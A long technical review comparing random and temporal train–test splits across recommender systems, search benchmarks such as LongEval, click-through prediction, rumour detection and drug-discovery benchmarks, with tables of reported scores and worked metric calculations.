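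score = text similarity to the last product + 0.5 × link weight (for direct links only)

A language model turns the two product descriptions into lists of numbers, and the text similarity compares those lists. If N people went from the last product to the candidate, the link weight is log(1 + N) divided by the largest such value among the last product's links.

For example, suppose a shopper's last purchase was a shampoo. In the training data, three people went on to buy a conditioner and one bought a comb, so the link weights are log 4/log 4 = 1 and log 2/log 4 = 0.5. If the text similarities are 0.8 for the conditioner and 0.6 for the comb, their scores are 1.3 and 0.85. A hair mask two links away with a similarity of 0.9 gets no bonus, so it scores 0.9 and ranks between them. A second version of the heuristic starts from the last two products.

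Under leave-one-out, the heuristic was best or second best on ten of 14 logs. Han and colleagues repeated the test on six of the logs with the protocol of Gusak and colleagues, which uses a cutoff at the 0.9 quantile and successive targets. The table gives Recall@10 in percent, first under leave-one-out and then under the temporal split, for the two-product heuristic and the five trained models that appear in both tests. SR-GNN applies a neural network to a graph of each user's history. HSTU reads the history as one long sequence of actions. TIGER and LETTER give every item a short code derived from its description and generate the next item's code piece by piece.

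| Log | SASRec | SR-GNN | HSTU | TIGER | LETTER | Graph heuristic | Tau, five trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 6.21 → 2.07 | 4.98 → 2.23 | 5.73 → 1.98 | 6.41 → 1.79 | 6.11 → 2.54 | 7.85 → 3.34 | -0.4 |
| Sports | 3.23 → 1.80 | 2.61 → 1.71 | 2.48 → 1.87 | 3.70 → 1.66 | 3.16 → 2.48 | 4.66 → 3.08 | -0.4 |
| CDs | 4.44 → 0.71 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 5.62 → 1.03 | 5.06 → 0.61 | 5.14 → 1.52 | 6.89 → 2.37 | 0.6 |
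| Delicious (bookmarks) | 11.56 → 8.80 | 7.52 → 2.00 | 8.21 → 3.19 | 6.82 → 8.60 | 4.60 → 4.09 | 12.12 → 10.46 | 0.2 |
| MovieLens-1M | 25.43 → 14.23 | 15.15 → 10.79 | 22.33 → 13.51 | 18.54 → 12.42 | 23.73 → 14.38 | 15.41 → 10.62 | 0.8 |
| Goodreads comics | 25.33 → 12.63 | 13.26 → 7.34 | 25.87 → 15.78 | 21.18 → 16.41 | 32.58 → 22.86 | 30.48 → 26.06 | 0.6 |

Every score except TIGER's on Delicious is lower under the temporal split than under leave-one-out. The heuristic beats all five trained models on four logs under leave-one-out and on five under the temporal split, but it loses badly on MovieLens-1M under both.

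The trained models change order much more here than in the study by Gusak and colleagues. On Beauty and Sports, TIGER drops from first of the five to last, and tau is negative. Some of this is noise, because a cutoff at the 0.9 quantile leaves about 6,100 test users on Beauty. A score of 2% therefore has a standard error of up to 0.18 percentage points, and four of the five models score between 1.79% and 2.23%. LETTER's lead over TIGER looks less likely to be noise.

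The heuristic's advantage mostly grew under a temporal split. On CDs its lead over the best of the five trained models went from 23% to 56%, and on Goodreads comics a 6% deficit became a 14% lead. Hidasi and Czapp argued that overlap in time between training and test data mainly inflates the scores of methods that memorise. The heuristic memorises which product followed which, so by their argument its advantage ought to have shrunk. One possible reason it grew is that the heuristic also relies on product descriptions, which go out of date more slowly than shopping patterns.

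#### Whether the trained models had a fair chance

A less flattering explanation is that the trained models were weak. Han and colleagues took the settings for each model from its original paper instead of tuning it on each log, and under the temporal split they trained only on rows from before the validation cutoff. (The heuristic's settings were fixed too, but it has far fewer of them.)

The results of Gusak and colleagues allow a rough check, because they used a Beauty log with the same numbers of users and products. Under leave-one-out, the heuristic's NDCG@10 was 0.051, compared with 0.033 for the untuned SASRec and 0.059 for the tuned SASRec of Gusak and colleagues. Under the temporal split, Han and colleagues report only Recall@10 for the heuristic, 0.033. With one target at a time, NDCG@10 can't be higher than Recall@10, and if the two have the same ratio as under leave-one-out, the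 heuristic's NDCG@10 is about 0.022. The tuned SASRec scored 0.022 before retraining and 0.040 after it, though the heuristic would presumably gain from newer data as well. The two set-ups may differ in small ways, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the heuristic is about level with a well-tuned neural model on this log.

Drawing level is still remarkable for a method with no training. Amazon review logs like this one appear in 86.6% of the 94 papers on generative recommendation that Han and colleagues surveyed. They trace the result to properties of the logs, which a split by date does not remove. On Beauty, a product has on average only 9.5 different successors in the training graph, so the last purchase narrows the choice to a short list. Older history adds little there: SASRec's Recall@10 under leave-one-out was 6.21% with full histories and 5.98% with only the last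 product. On MovieLens-1M, a film has 79 successors on average and longer histories help a lot, so the heuristic fails there under either split.

A temporal split therefore makes a test more realistic, but not necessarily harder. If the last item and a product description are enough to predict the next purchase, the test can't show whether a model can use long histories, wherever the cutoff is. MovieLens-1M, by contrast, separates the simple method from the trained ones, but its timeline is poorly suited to a temporal split.

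### One name, several tests

Two other comparisons from 2026 use a temporal split but no leave-one-out split, so they can't show whether the choice of split changed the ranking of the models. They do show that the term "temporal split" can refer to a range of procedures.

*What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve recommenders on three logs, training on the earliest 70% of interactions, validating on the next 13% and testing on the last 17%. A different model had the best NDCG@10 on each log. SASRec, the only conventional model of the twelve, came fourth on short videos, seventh on business reviews and tenth on video games. Each test user received a single list, scored against everything the user did later in the test period. This is the "all targets" option, whose results agreed least with those for successive targets, so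 the order of the twelve might be quite different for a site that updates its suggestions after every click. The experiment also excluded cold items from the targets, which hides any advantage that models using item descriptions might have on new products.

*Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) follows the advice of Gusak and colleagues more closely. Its temporal split puts 90% of the data in training, 5% in validation and 5% in testing, with last targets for validation and random targets for the test. The final models are retrained on the training and validation data together, and each test score is averaged over ten random seeds. The spread between seeds is also used to decide when two algorithms are tied, which would have helped with the close scores on Dunnhumby and Beauty.

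Some of the logs in that study have no timestamps, however, and the protocol assigns them random dates. Sorting rows by a random date and cutting the list at 90% is a random split by interaction. The "temporal" scores on those logs therefore carry no information about time, and pooling them with the others mixes random-split results with temporal-split results.

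## Studies that follow recommenders and search systems over time

Researchers score systems on a series of later periods to learn how quickly their scores fall and whether today's best system will still be the best next year. A single temporal split can't show either. Some researchers freeze a trained model and test it on later and later data to measure how fast it goes stale. Others retrain the same methods at every step, much as in a rolling evaluation, to see whether a comparison between methods lasts. A company that retrains every night largely avoids stale models, but it may still have chosen the wrong method.

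### How fast a frozen recommender goes stale

*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a study done partly at Spotify, measures directly how a recommender's scores change over time. The log covers about 10,000 listeners and about 10 million tracks and podcasts. The researchers trained the sequential recommender HSTU on everything from 2015 to the end of 2021, then scored it on later listening without updating it. The table gives each score as a fraction of the initial one.

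| Test data after 1 January 2022 | NDCG@10 | Hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| One month | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| One year | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Three years | 0.691 | 0.630 |

About a quarter of the three-year loss in NDCG@10 happened within the first month. The paper doesn't specify which data the initial score comes from. If they overlap with the training period, part of the first 3% drop is the usual gap between familiar and new records. Related tables describe the tests as running "up to" one week or one year after the cutoff. If these test sets are also cumulative, 0.882 is an average over the whole year, and the model scored lower than that by December.

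The researchers also updated copies of the model every six months. Adding a random fifth of the new data each time closed 38% of the gap between the frozen model and a fully updated one after a year, and 42% after three years. Choosing a fifth whose effect on the model's weights resembled that of the latest month's data, with a penalty for near-duplicates, closed 72% of the gap after a year and 78% after three.

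In an appendix experiment that matters more for benchmark design, the researchers trained HSTU on only part of the data from before 2022. They chose that part either at random or by similarity, taking the histories most and least like a recent sample. The table gives NDCG@10 relative to a model trained on all the data and tested on the same period.

| Data kept | Chosen by | Tested up to one week | Tested up to one year |
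|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Chance | 0.829 | 0.960 |
| 20% | Similarity | 0.867 | 0.912 |
| 10% | Chance | 0.700 | 0.907 |
| 10% | Similarity | 0.769 | 0.806 |

With the same cutoff and the same models, similarity does better on a one-week test and chance does better on a one-year test. The paper's explanation is that broad coverage matters more at longer horizons. The result comes from one log and one architecture, but it shows that the length of the test period can change which of two systems looks better, even when neither had access to future data.

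### Later periods and unseen users

In *HORIZON*, Goel, Chitale and colleagues (2026) try to separate the effects of new users and changing tastes, which usually occur together over time. They merged every product category of the Amazon review log into a single benchmark with 54 million users and 35 million products, and set the cutoff at 2020. To limit computation, they trained on only 100,000 users, then tested on both those users and others held out of training. For each group, they separately scored predictions of the last review before the cutoff and of every review after the cutoff, showing the model each review before it predicted the next. The table gives Recall in percent for two sequential recommenders.

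| Test users and targets | SASRec, top 10 | BERT4Rec, top 10 | SASRec, top 100 | BERT4Rec, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training users, before the cutoff | 34.1 | 33.9 | 46.6 | 42.9 |
| New users, before the cutoff | 26.2 | 17.8 | 34.6 | 34.7 |
| Training users, after the cutoff | 6.2 | 2.8 | 11.0 | 17.8 |
| New users, after the cutoff | 6.7 | 2.8 | 11.6 | 18.9 |

SASRec's Recall@10 was 23% lower for new users and 82% lower after the cutoff. After the cutoff, it made little difference whether the user had appeared in the training data. The comparison between SASRec and BERT4Rec also changed. Before the cutoff, they performed about equally on the top 10, and SASRec did better on the top 100. Afterwards, SASRec was more than twice as good on the top 10, but BERT4Rec did better on the top 100.

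The 82% should not be read as a rate of decay, because the tests before and after the cutoff differ in other ways. The tests before the cutoff are leave-one-out tests, so the training data contain other people's later reviews. They also look suspiciously easy. Their Recall@10 of 34% is more than five times SASRec's leave-one-out score on the far smaller Beauty log, so many of the targets may be near-repeats of something in the user's history. The tests after the cutoff are probably harder because the training data cover few of the products. If the 100,000 training users wrote about nine reviews each, the average for the log, they reviewed at most about 900,000 of the 35 million products.

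Goel and colleagues attribute the drop to models that identify a product only by its ID number and so can't use a new product's resemblance to old ones. They also tested the obvious remedy, text descriptions, with discouraging results. They had language models turn a user's history into ten search queries, then retrieved products by text. The best of three small models, Qwen3-8B, reached a Recall@10 of about 2% on held-out users. It wasn't trained on the log, though, so this result is weak evidence about models that combine text with behaviour.

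### Items that did not exist at training time

New products also explain part of the decay. Generative recommenders such as TIGER, which predict the next item by generating its code token by token, were supposed to handle them. A new item gets a code as soon as it has a description, so in principle the model can recommend it before anyone has bought it.

Peng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?*, tested this on seven logs. They cut each log into five consecutive windows and ran three tests per log, each time training on the early windows, tuning on the next and testing on the one after that. The table shows TIGER's results on five of the logs, averaged over the three tests. A user counts as a hit if any of the top 20 items is one of the user's targets.

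| Log | Targets that are cold items | Hit rate at 20, items seen in training | Hit rate at 20, cold items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Sports | 94.7% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| Sephora (beauty products) | 77.3% | 33.7% | 0% |
| WikiLife (places in people's lives) | 56.9% | 39.1% | 0.10% |
| WeiboTech (social media) | 38.5% | 41.0% | 0% |
| WeiboDaily (social media) | 25.3% | 75.9% | 0.31% |

A model that scores about zero on cold items loses overall accuracy in proportion to their share of the targets, even if it predicts old items as well as before.

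The failure occurs because a new item's code can combine known tokens in a sequence that never occurred in training. The first token places an item in a broad region, and each later token describes what the earlier ones left out. Suppose a new running shoe gets the code 12-7-45-3, and the training data contain 12-7-31-3 and 30-2-45-8. Every token of the new code appears in the same position in the training data, but 45 never follows 12-7, so the model gives that sequence a very low probability. On WeiboDaily, all the tokens of every cold target had occurred in training, but TIGER's Recall@20 on these targets was only 0.09%. It was 1.4% for the 1% of cold targets whose first three tokens had occurred in the same order in training.

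Peng and colleagues then gave the model the first two tokens of the right answer. On WeiboDaily this raised the share of complete codes it got right from 12% to 75% for items seen in training, but only to 1.5% for cold ones, so the model usually fails to generate a new item's code even when given the right start. A variant that scores every candidate item directly, instead of generating a code, raised the hit rate on cold items from 0.02% to 1.4% on Sports and from zero to 2.9% on WeiboTech. On WeiboDaily, however, the hit rate on items seen in training fell from 76% to 33%.

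The cold shares are higher than most companies would face. The windows hold unequal amounts of data, and the first Sports test, which had three training sequences, counts as much in the average as the last, which had 904. Peng and colleagues also did not retrain on the tuning window before testing, so every item released during that window counts as cold, although a recommender in service would have had time to learn about it. These problems are less likely to explain the near-zero scores on cold items, which also appear on the Weibo logs, where the training sets are larger.

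### Whether the order of recommenders lasts

Falling scores would matter less to researchers if every method's scores fell together. In *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Scheidt and Beel (2021) checked this for six classic methods on ten logs, including versions of MovieLens, Netflix, Yelp and Amazon reviews. At each step, usually a year, they took all the data up to that point, held out the last 20% of each user's ratings, and tuned and trained every method from scratch. Scores changed over time on nine of the ten logs. The methods' scores mostly rose and fell together, sometimes by a large amount. On Amazon's toy reviews, the NDCG of the method that was best on the full log ranged from 0.096 down to 0.012.

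The study's main result is that the order of the methods changed on 60% of the logs. This presumably refers to the six logs on which the order by NDCG changed three or more times. The order by NDCG changed at least once on nine logs, but the best method changed on only two. Judged by the error in predicted star ratings, the best method changed on six. Most changes came early, when there was little data. On the toy reviews, the order kept changing until the tenth year and then held for the last five.

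The design can't separate the effects of time and log size, because the log grows at every step. Each test also holds out ratings by date within each user, so it leaks later data into training, as leave-one-out does. The study is stronger evidence that comparisons on small, early logs are fragile than that an established ranking will later change.

Old training data can change the ranking of methods much more. In *Are We Forgetting Something?*, Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals (2022) fixed a cutoff and trained each method on only the most recent hours before it, tuning the length of that window as a hyperparameter. They compared the results with those from training on all data before the cutoff. The table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings of the methods before and after tuning the window.

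| Log | Best window for the most-popular baseline | Its NDCG@10, all data → best window | Kendall's tau, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa (news, 7 days) | 1 hour | 0.37% → 12.57% | -0.71 |
| A private news log, 7 days | 1 hour | 0.95% → 4.82% | -0.43 |
| Yoochoose (shop, 182 days) | 25 hours | 0.36% → 1.12% | 1.00 |
| A private shop log, 98 days | 3 hours | 0.71% → 0.82% | 1.00 |
| CosmeticsShop, 152 days | 286 hours | 0.88% → 1.07% | 1.00 |

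On Adressa, only three of the 21 pairs of methods kept their order. With all the data, the neural recommender GRU4Rec came first and the most-popular list came last. With tuned windows, the most-popular list came first and GRU4Rec came last. Neither comparison used future data, so a researcher could not have told from a correct cutoff alone which result to trust. On the three shop logs, the order did not change.

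GRU4Rec fell to last place partly because of tuning. Verachtert and colleagues gave every method six hours to search for settings, and only GRU4Rec had not converged by the end. On both news logs, its test score was lower after tuning the window than before. Each news result also comes from a single half-day of test data. But the main lesson for news held on live sites. At one site, Verachtert and colleagues cut the window for a list of popular articles from three hours to one, and clicks on the list rose by 7% over three days, compared with a 10% gain in the offline test. At another site, a two-hour window drew 7% to 8% more clicks over two weeks than windows of six or ten hours.

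### Following a search engine through monthly snapshots

Search researchers normally use a test collection, which consists of documents, queries, and relevance judgments that record which documents answer which queries. This is called the Cranfield paradigm. Scores are easy to compare because everyone searches the same documents for the same queries, but the collection stays fixed as the web changes.

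LongEval, an annual shared task at the European evaluation forum CLEF, tests systems on a series of collections from different times instead of one fixed collection. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition. Its web task uses monthly snapshots from Qwant, a French search engine, each with its own documents and real user queries. The organisers derive relevance judgments from clicks, using a statistical model of how people work through a page of results. Teams built their systems with the snapshots from June 2022 to February 2023, which came with judgments, and ran them unchanged on the six from March to August 2023.

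A falling score over six such snapshots is hard to interpret, because the queries and judgments change along with the documents. August's queries may just be harder. The organisers therefore use a measure of raw change and two that compare each system with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024), in *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation*, set out the formulas, with S for the system's average score, B for BM25's, and a prime for the later snapshot:

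result delta = (S - S′) / S

change in relative improvement = (S - B)/B - (S′ - B′)/B′

effect ratio = (S′ - B′) / (S - B)

A system that holds up perfectly has a result delta of 0, a change of 0 in its relative lead over BM25, and an effect ratio of 1. The entry from a team called RISE scored an NDCG@10 of 0.487 in March and 0.381 in August, a result delta of 0.22, or a loss of 22%. BM25 went from 0.282 to 0.254 over the same period, so RISE's lead shrank from 73% to 50%, a change of 0.23. The effect ratio is 0.127/0.205 = 0.62, meaning RISE kept 62% of its absolute advantage. The published figures differ slightly because the organisers leave out queries for which BM25 returned nothing. Comparing with BM25 corrects for a harder month only if the month is equally hard for both systems, which nobody can guarantee.

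Across all the entries in the web task, the order was very stable. Kendall's tau was 0.930 between March and May and 0.893 between March and August. The stability came mostly from the large gaps between good and weak systems. Near the top, things moved:

| System | What it uses | March | August | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACOON, run 1 | Judgments from past months, language-model rewriting of queries | 0.546 | 0.368 | 33% |
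| Boosting baseline | Promotes documents already judged relevant to the same query | 0.529 | 0.374 | 29% |
| RISE | Page titles, web addresses, language-model rewriting of queries | 0.487 | 0.381 | 22% |
| 3DS2A, reranked | Keyword matching and text similarity | 0.402 | 0.337 | 16% |
| BM25 | Keyword matching | 0.282 | 0.254 | 10% |

The top three systems in August had been in the opposite order in March. The two that reused past judgments dropped the most in score, probably because fewer of the old queries and documents remained. Their earlier scores were high enough that they still ranked near the top.

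Scores can rise or fall over time, depending on the starting point. Cancellieri and colleagues report that scores rose on average in the 2023 edition and fell in 2024, and they describe the 2025 decline as slight overall, although the editions share some snapshots. Keller and colleagues followed BM25 and five stronger systems on the 124 queries that occurred in all three of their snapshots, and saw scores rise between June and September 2022. The four best systems in June, two of which had tied, ranked in reverse order in September. They were within 0.010 of each other in June and within 0.016 in September, so with so few queries the reversal is probably noise.

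LongEval's newer task, on searching scientific papers, had the least stable ranking of systems, with a tau of 0.500 between late 2024 and January 2025. Science changes very little in a month or two. The first test set had only 99 queries and the second had 492 new ones, and some keyword systems nearly tripled their scores between the two sets, so the choice of queries probably explains more of the instability than time does.

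### Documentation snapshots a year apart

The best evidence that a retrieval benchmark can be almost unaffected by time comes from *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026). The study took 203 questions that programmers had asked on Stack Overflow about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, and searched for answers in ten code repositories as they stood in October 2024 and in October 2025. The corpus changed a great deal in that year, and LangChain's own repository lost two thirds of its documents through reorganisation.

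Each question had a list of key facts that a good answer needs, 640 in all, which a language model had extracted from the Stack Overflow answers. A second language model judged which documents in the pooled results of four retrieval methods supported which facts. In the 2025 corpus, 639 of the 640 facts still had at least one supporting document, so 202 of the 203 questions remained fully answerable.

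The share of supporting documents held in LangChain's repository fell from 50.9% in 2024 to 24.8% a year later. For one question about a failed import, the number of supporting documents rose from 12 to 26, and LlamaIndex, a competing toolkit, replaced LangChain as the largest source.

Kuissi and colleagues then ran BM25 and 13 embedding models, which turn the question and the document into lists of numbers and compare them, on both snapshots. These 14 retrievers form 91 pairs, so Kendall's tau can be converted into the number of pairs that changed order.

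| Score | What it measures | Kendall's tau | Pairs that changed places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@50 | Share of supporting documents in the top 50 | 0.978 | 1 |
| α-nDCG@10 | Ranking quality, with credit for variety | 0.846 | 7 |
| Coverage@20 | Share of key facts that the top 20 support | 0.692 | 14 |

Only two models swapped places on Recall@50. One went from 0.362 in 2024 to 0.372 in 2025, and the other went from 0.374 to 0.371. The ranking on Coverage@20 was less stable because many of the models in the middle had almost the same score. BGE's increase from 0.794 to 0.828, for instance, moved it from ninth place to a tie for fourth.

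Some of this stability comes from the design, which kept the questions and key facts the same and changed only the documents. The test therefore has none of the questions about new features that programmers were asking in late 2025. It also counts a 2024 fact as supported wherever any document supports it, even if the fact is no longer good advice. The ten repositories include those of LangChain's competitors, where its old content tends to reappear. In both years, the pool of judged documents came partly from BM25 and three of the 13 embedding models, so any advantage this gave them would have persisted. Several of the models came out in 2025 or later, so their training data may include text written after the first snapshot. Kuissi and colleagues expect a corpus like Wikipedia to behave differently, because the correct answer to a question can change there.

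### Why text retrievers can keep their order when recommenders do not

New items probably hurt many recommenders more than new documents hurt text retrievers because recommenders rely more on past behaviour. BM25 or an embedding model scores a new page the same way as an old one, by comparing its words with the query. SASRec has a useful vector for an item only after people have interacted with it. TIGER starts from item descriptions but still needs to have seen similar codes in training. The size of the effect depends on how heavily each method relies on past behaviour. The LongEval results are consistent with this: among search systems tested on the same months, the scores of those that drew on past judgments fell about 30% by August, compared with 10% for plain keyword matching.

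Word meanings also change more slowly than demand. A question about loading a PDF has much the same answer a year later, though the answer may be in another repository. The most popular article on a news site changes by the afternoon, which is why a one-hour window worked best there.

Whether systems change rank over time also depends on the size of the gaps between their scores, in both search and recommendation. In the documentation study, Recall@50 ranged from 0.170 to 0.436 across models in 2024, and no model's score changed by more than 0.016 in a year. Changes that small can reorder only systems with similar scores. The systems that swapped places in the 2022 Qwant snapshots had similar scores from the start, as did SASRec and BERT4Rec on the top 10 before the cutoff in HORIZON.

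So whether systems keep their order over time does not depend only on whether they do search or recommendation. In the study by Verachtert and colleagues, recommenders kept exactly the same order on three shop logs even though the amount of old data in training changed. Search systems, however, changed order when tested on scientific papers. By this argument, a search engine that learns its ranking from its own click log should age more like a recommender. LongEval has the data to test that, but in 2025 no team trained or fine-tuned a retrieval model on the earlier snapshots.

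## Random against temporal splits in other predictive systems

Fraud detectors, click predictors and delivery-time estimators also learn from dated records, and researchers often test them on random splits. These systems predict one label per record instead of ranking a catalogue, so unreleased items and popularity counts don't affect the comparison between random and temporal splits. This makes it easier to see how much of the difference in scores comes from change over time alone.

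The usual metric in these fields is AUC, which for a fraud detector is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An AUC of 0.80 means the detector orders 80 of every 100 such pairs correctly, and a gain of 0.02 means it orders two more correctly. AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

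### A control for training size

A temporal split usually trains on fewer rows than a random one, which lowers its score even if nothing changes over time. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, removes this effect with a control. For example, on a table of 6,000 rows sorted by date, walk-forward evaluation (rolling evaluation with an expanding window) trains on the first 1,000 rows and tests on the next 1,000, then trains on the first 2,000, and so on up to 5,000. The average training set has 3,000 rows, while five-fold cross-validation trains on 4,800. Roth's control shuffles the rows and then runs the walk-forward scheme with the same block sizes. Roth subtracts the walk-forward AUC from the control's AUC and calls the difference the pure temporal effect.

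| Tables | Number | Average pure temporal effect (AUC) | Share of tables with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real timestamps, not financial | 14 | +0.023 | 57% |
| Columns that only look like dates, such as hours worked per week | 23 | +0.002 | not reported |
| Exchange rates | 92 | -0.006 | 42% |

A few tables produce most of the +0.023. Only eight of the 14 have a positive effect, close to the seven expected by chance. Roth names credit card fraud (+0.12), an electricity market (+0.03), a drug directory (+0.03) and road safety (+0.02), which together make up about 0.20 of the 14 tables' total of 0.32. The fraud figure comes from a sample of 20,000 rows, and the effect on the full table of 284,000 rows was only +0.013. If the average uses the sample figure, switching to the full-table figure lowers it to about 0.015.

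The exchange rates serve as a check on the method. Roth argues that prices in an efficient market have no temporal pattern to exploit, so a large gap between the splits on this data would point to a fault in the procedure. The check is reasonable, but it is little help in measuring drift, because if nothing predicts the rates, a model scores close to 0.5 under either split, however much the market changes.

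Roth's other experiments provide comparisons for the +0.023. Across 2,047 tables, choosing the best of ten models by their test scores raised AUC by 0.040 on average. Normalising the features over training and test rows together, the leak that *REFORMS* uses as its example, had no measurable effect.

Roth concludes that random cross-validation is adequate for typical benchmark tables, which have no temporal structure. It is hard to know how many tables fit that description, because most public tables have lost their dates. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 tables from existing benchmarks and judged that 53 might drift because people had collected the data over time. Only 15 came with timestamps. Roth searched 1,853 tables and found 14 usable ones outside finance. Nobody can compare random and temporal splits on the rest, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

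### The same log at two cutoffs

Advertising systems predict the chance that a person will click on an advertisement. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026; not the Liu cited earlier) compared random and temporal splits on Avazu, a log of 40.4 million advertisements shown over ten days in October 2014. The training data covered 21–25 October in one temporal split and 22–26 October in the other, and the test data covered the next four days in each case. The random split drew its training and test rows from all ten days.

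The three models were logistic regression and two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2. The table compares the random split with the first test day after each cutoff.

| Model | AUC, random minus temporal: first cutoff | Second cutoff | Calibration error under the random split, as a share of the temporal figure: first cutoff | Second cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.0135 | -0.0002 | 55% | 52% |
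| DeepFM | +0.0139 | +0.0008 | 55% | 96% |
| DCN-v2 | +0.0141 | -0.0009 | 74% | 117% |

Moving the cutoff by one day made the AUC gap disappear. Liu notes that training size may explain part of this change, since the random split had 4.00 million training rows, compared with 3.34 million for the first cutoff and 3.95 million for the second.

Training-set size can't be the main explanation, though. The models from the first cutoff were trained on the same rows for all four test days, yet the random split's AUC advantage over them ranged from -0.0042 to +0.0157 across those days. At the second cutoff, where the training sets are nearly the same size, the advantage returned on the third and fourth test days, at +0.0087 to +0.0189. Testing only on 27 October would have suggested that the choice of split makes no difference to AUC.

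#### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual click rates. An advertiser typically bids the predicted click probability multiplied by the value of a click. If every prediction is 10% too high, AUC stays the same but the advertiser overpays.

Liu measures the expected calibration error by sorting the predictions into 15 equal-width bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the actual click rate. The error is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. If 90% of the predictions fall in a bin with an average prediction of 10% and a click rate of 11%, and the rest fall in a bin with an average prediction of 50% and a click rate of 40%, the error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019.

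For logistic regression at the first cutoff, the calibration error was 0.0051 under the random split and 0.0092 under the temporal one, so the random split made the model look almost twice as well calibrated as it was. When Liu repeated the training with other random seeds, the random-split error stayed between 55% and 62% of the temporal-split error. For the two neural networks, this ratio varied widely between seeds, and in one run DCN-v2 looked slightly worse under the random split.

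Calibration is probably more sensitive to the split because the click rate changes over time. It ranged from 15.2% to 18.2% across the test days, while a random split gives the training and test rows nearly the same rate. The random split gave the lower calibration error in 20 to 23 of the 24 combinations of model, cutoff and test day, depending on the seed. For logistic regression at the second cutoff, both splits gave the same AUC on the first test day, but the random split gave only half the calibration error that the temporal split did.

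Errors of this size may have little effect on profit. When Liu corrected the predictions using recent data and ran a simulated auction, profit changed by between -0.21% and +0.26%. However, the simulation drew competing bids from a fixed random distribution, and errors might reduce profit more against real competitors.

### Records that resemble each other

The largest gaps come from rumour detection, which labels social media posts as rumours or not. Many posts repeat the same story within a few days, so a random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) compares a random split with a split by date on four benchmarks. The table gives results for the language model BERT. F1 is a score out of 100 that accounts for both false alarms and missed rumours. A near-copy is a test post that a few small edits would turn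 into a training post.

| Benchmark | F1, random split | F1, split by date | Near-copies in the test, random split | Near-copies, split by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 35 of 149 | 3 of 148 |
| Twitter 16 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 26 of 83 | 6 of 82 |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 73.7 | 181 of 1,161 | 39 of 1,161 |
| Weibo | 91.2 | 87.5 | 129 of 933 | 41 of 933 |

Near-copies explain little of the drop in accuracy. In the random split of Twitter 15, BERT labelled all 35 near-copies correctly, but it also labelled 102 of the other 114 posts correctly (89%). Under the split by date, it labelled 85 of 148 correctly (57%). Mu and colleagues attribute the overestimate to overlapping topics, which includes posts about the same event in different words. For instance, the random split had ten similar posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker, six in the training set and four in the test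 set. Once deployed, a detector mostly has to classify posts about events that began after its training data end.

Another problem with Twitter 16 and Weibo is that their rumours and non-rumours come from different periods, so any word that indicates a post's date also indicates its label. Mu and colleagues had to split the rumours and non-rumours by date separately on these two benchmarks, which doesn't remove that shortcut. BERT's small drop on Weibo, from 91.2 to 87.5, may therefore overstate how well it classifies new rumours.

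#### Near-duplicates that a date split keeps

In drug discovery, splitting by date leaves many similar molecules in both the training and validation sets, because chemists tend to make variants of their current best molecules. *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization* (Wallach and Heifets, 2017) cites earlier work by Kearnes and colleagues, who found that many validation molecules can be near-duplicates of training molecules even when the split by date leaks nothing.

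Wallach and Heifets measure how far a benchmark rewards simply copying the label of the most similar training molecule:

bias = (AA - AI) + (II - IA)

AA is high when active validation molecules lie close to active training molecules, and AI is high when they lie close to inactive ones. II and IA similarly measure how close inactive validation molecules lie to inactive and active training molecules, respectively. A bias near zero means that the nearest training molecule does not help predict the label.

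They measured this bias in a benchmark covering 560 drug targets, whose creators had already put clusters of similar molecules on the same side of the split. The vast majority of targets still had a positive bias. Across targets, the bias correlated at 0.84 with the AUC of a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. Much of the variation in apparent skill could therefore come from how easily each target could be solved by lookup.

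Whether near-duplicates of training molecules in a temporal split's test set are a fault depends on how chemists will use the model. Wallach and Heifets argue that a benchmark should contain the kind of novelty expected in use. If a team wants predictions for next month's variants of a known molecule, the test should include near-duplicates, and a temporal split includes them in about the right proportion. If the team wants to search a library of unfamiliar molecules, a temporal split is too easy, and the team also has to separate training and test molecules by similarity.

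### Cases where the temporal split gives the lower error

A cascade is the chain of reposts, citations or forwards that starts from one post, paper or product. The task is to watch a cascade for a while and predict how much more it will grow. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, tested seven models under a random split of whole cascades and under a temporal split. The scores are errors on a logarithmic scale, so lower is better. The table gives the change in each model's error from the random split to the temporal one, and Kendall's tau between the model rankings under the two splits.

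| Dataset | Length of each time window | Change in error under the temporal split | Models with a higher error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS (citations of physics papers) | 5 years | +38% to +151% | 7 of 7 | 0.24 |
| Twitter | 2 days | -8% to +10% | 1 of 7 | 0.71 |
| Weibo | 1 hour | -27% to +55% | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Taoke (product promotions) | 1 day | -45% to +32% | 3 of 7 | 0.81 |

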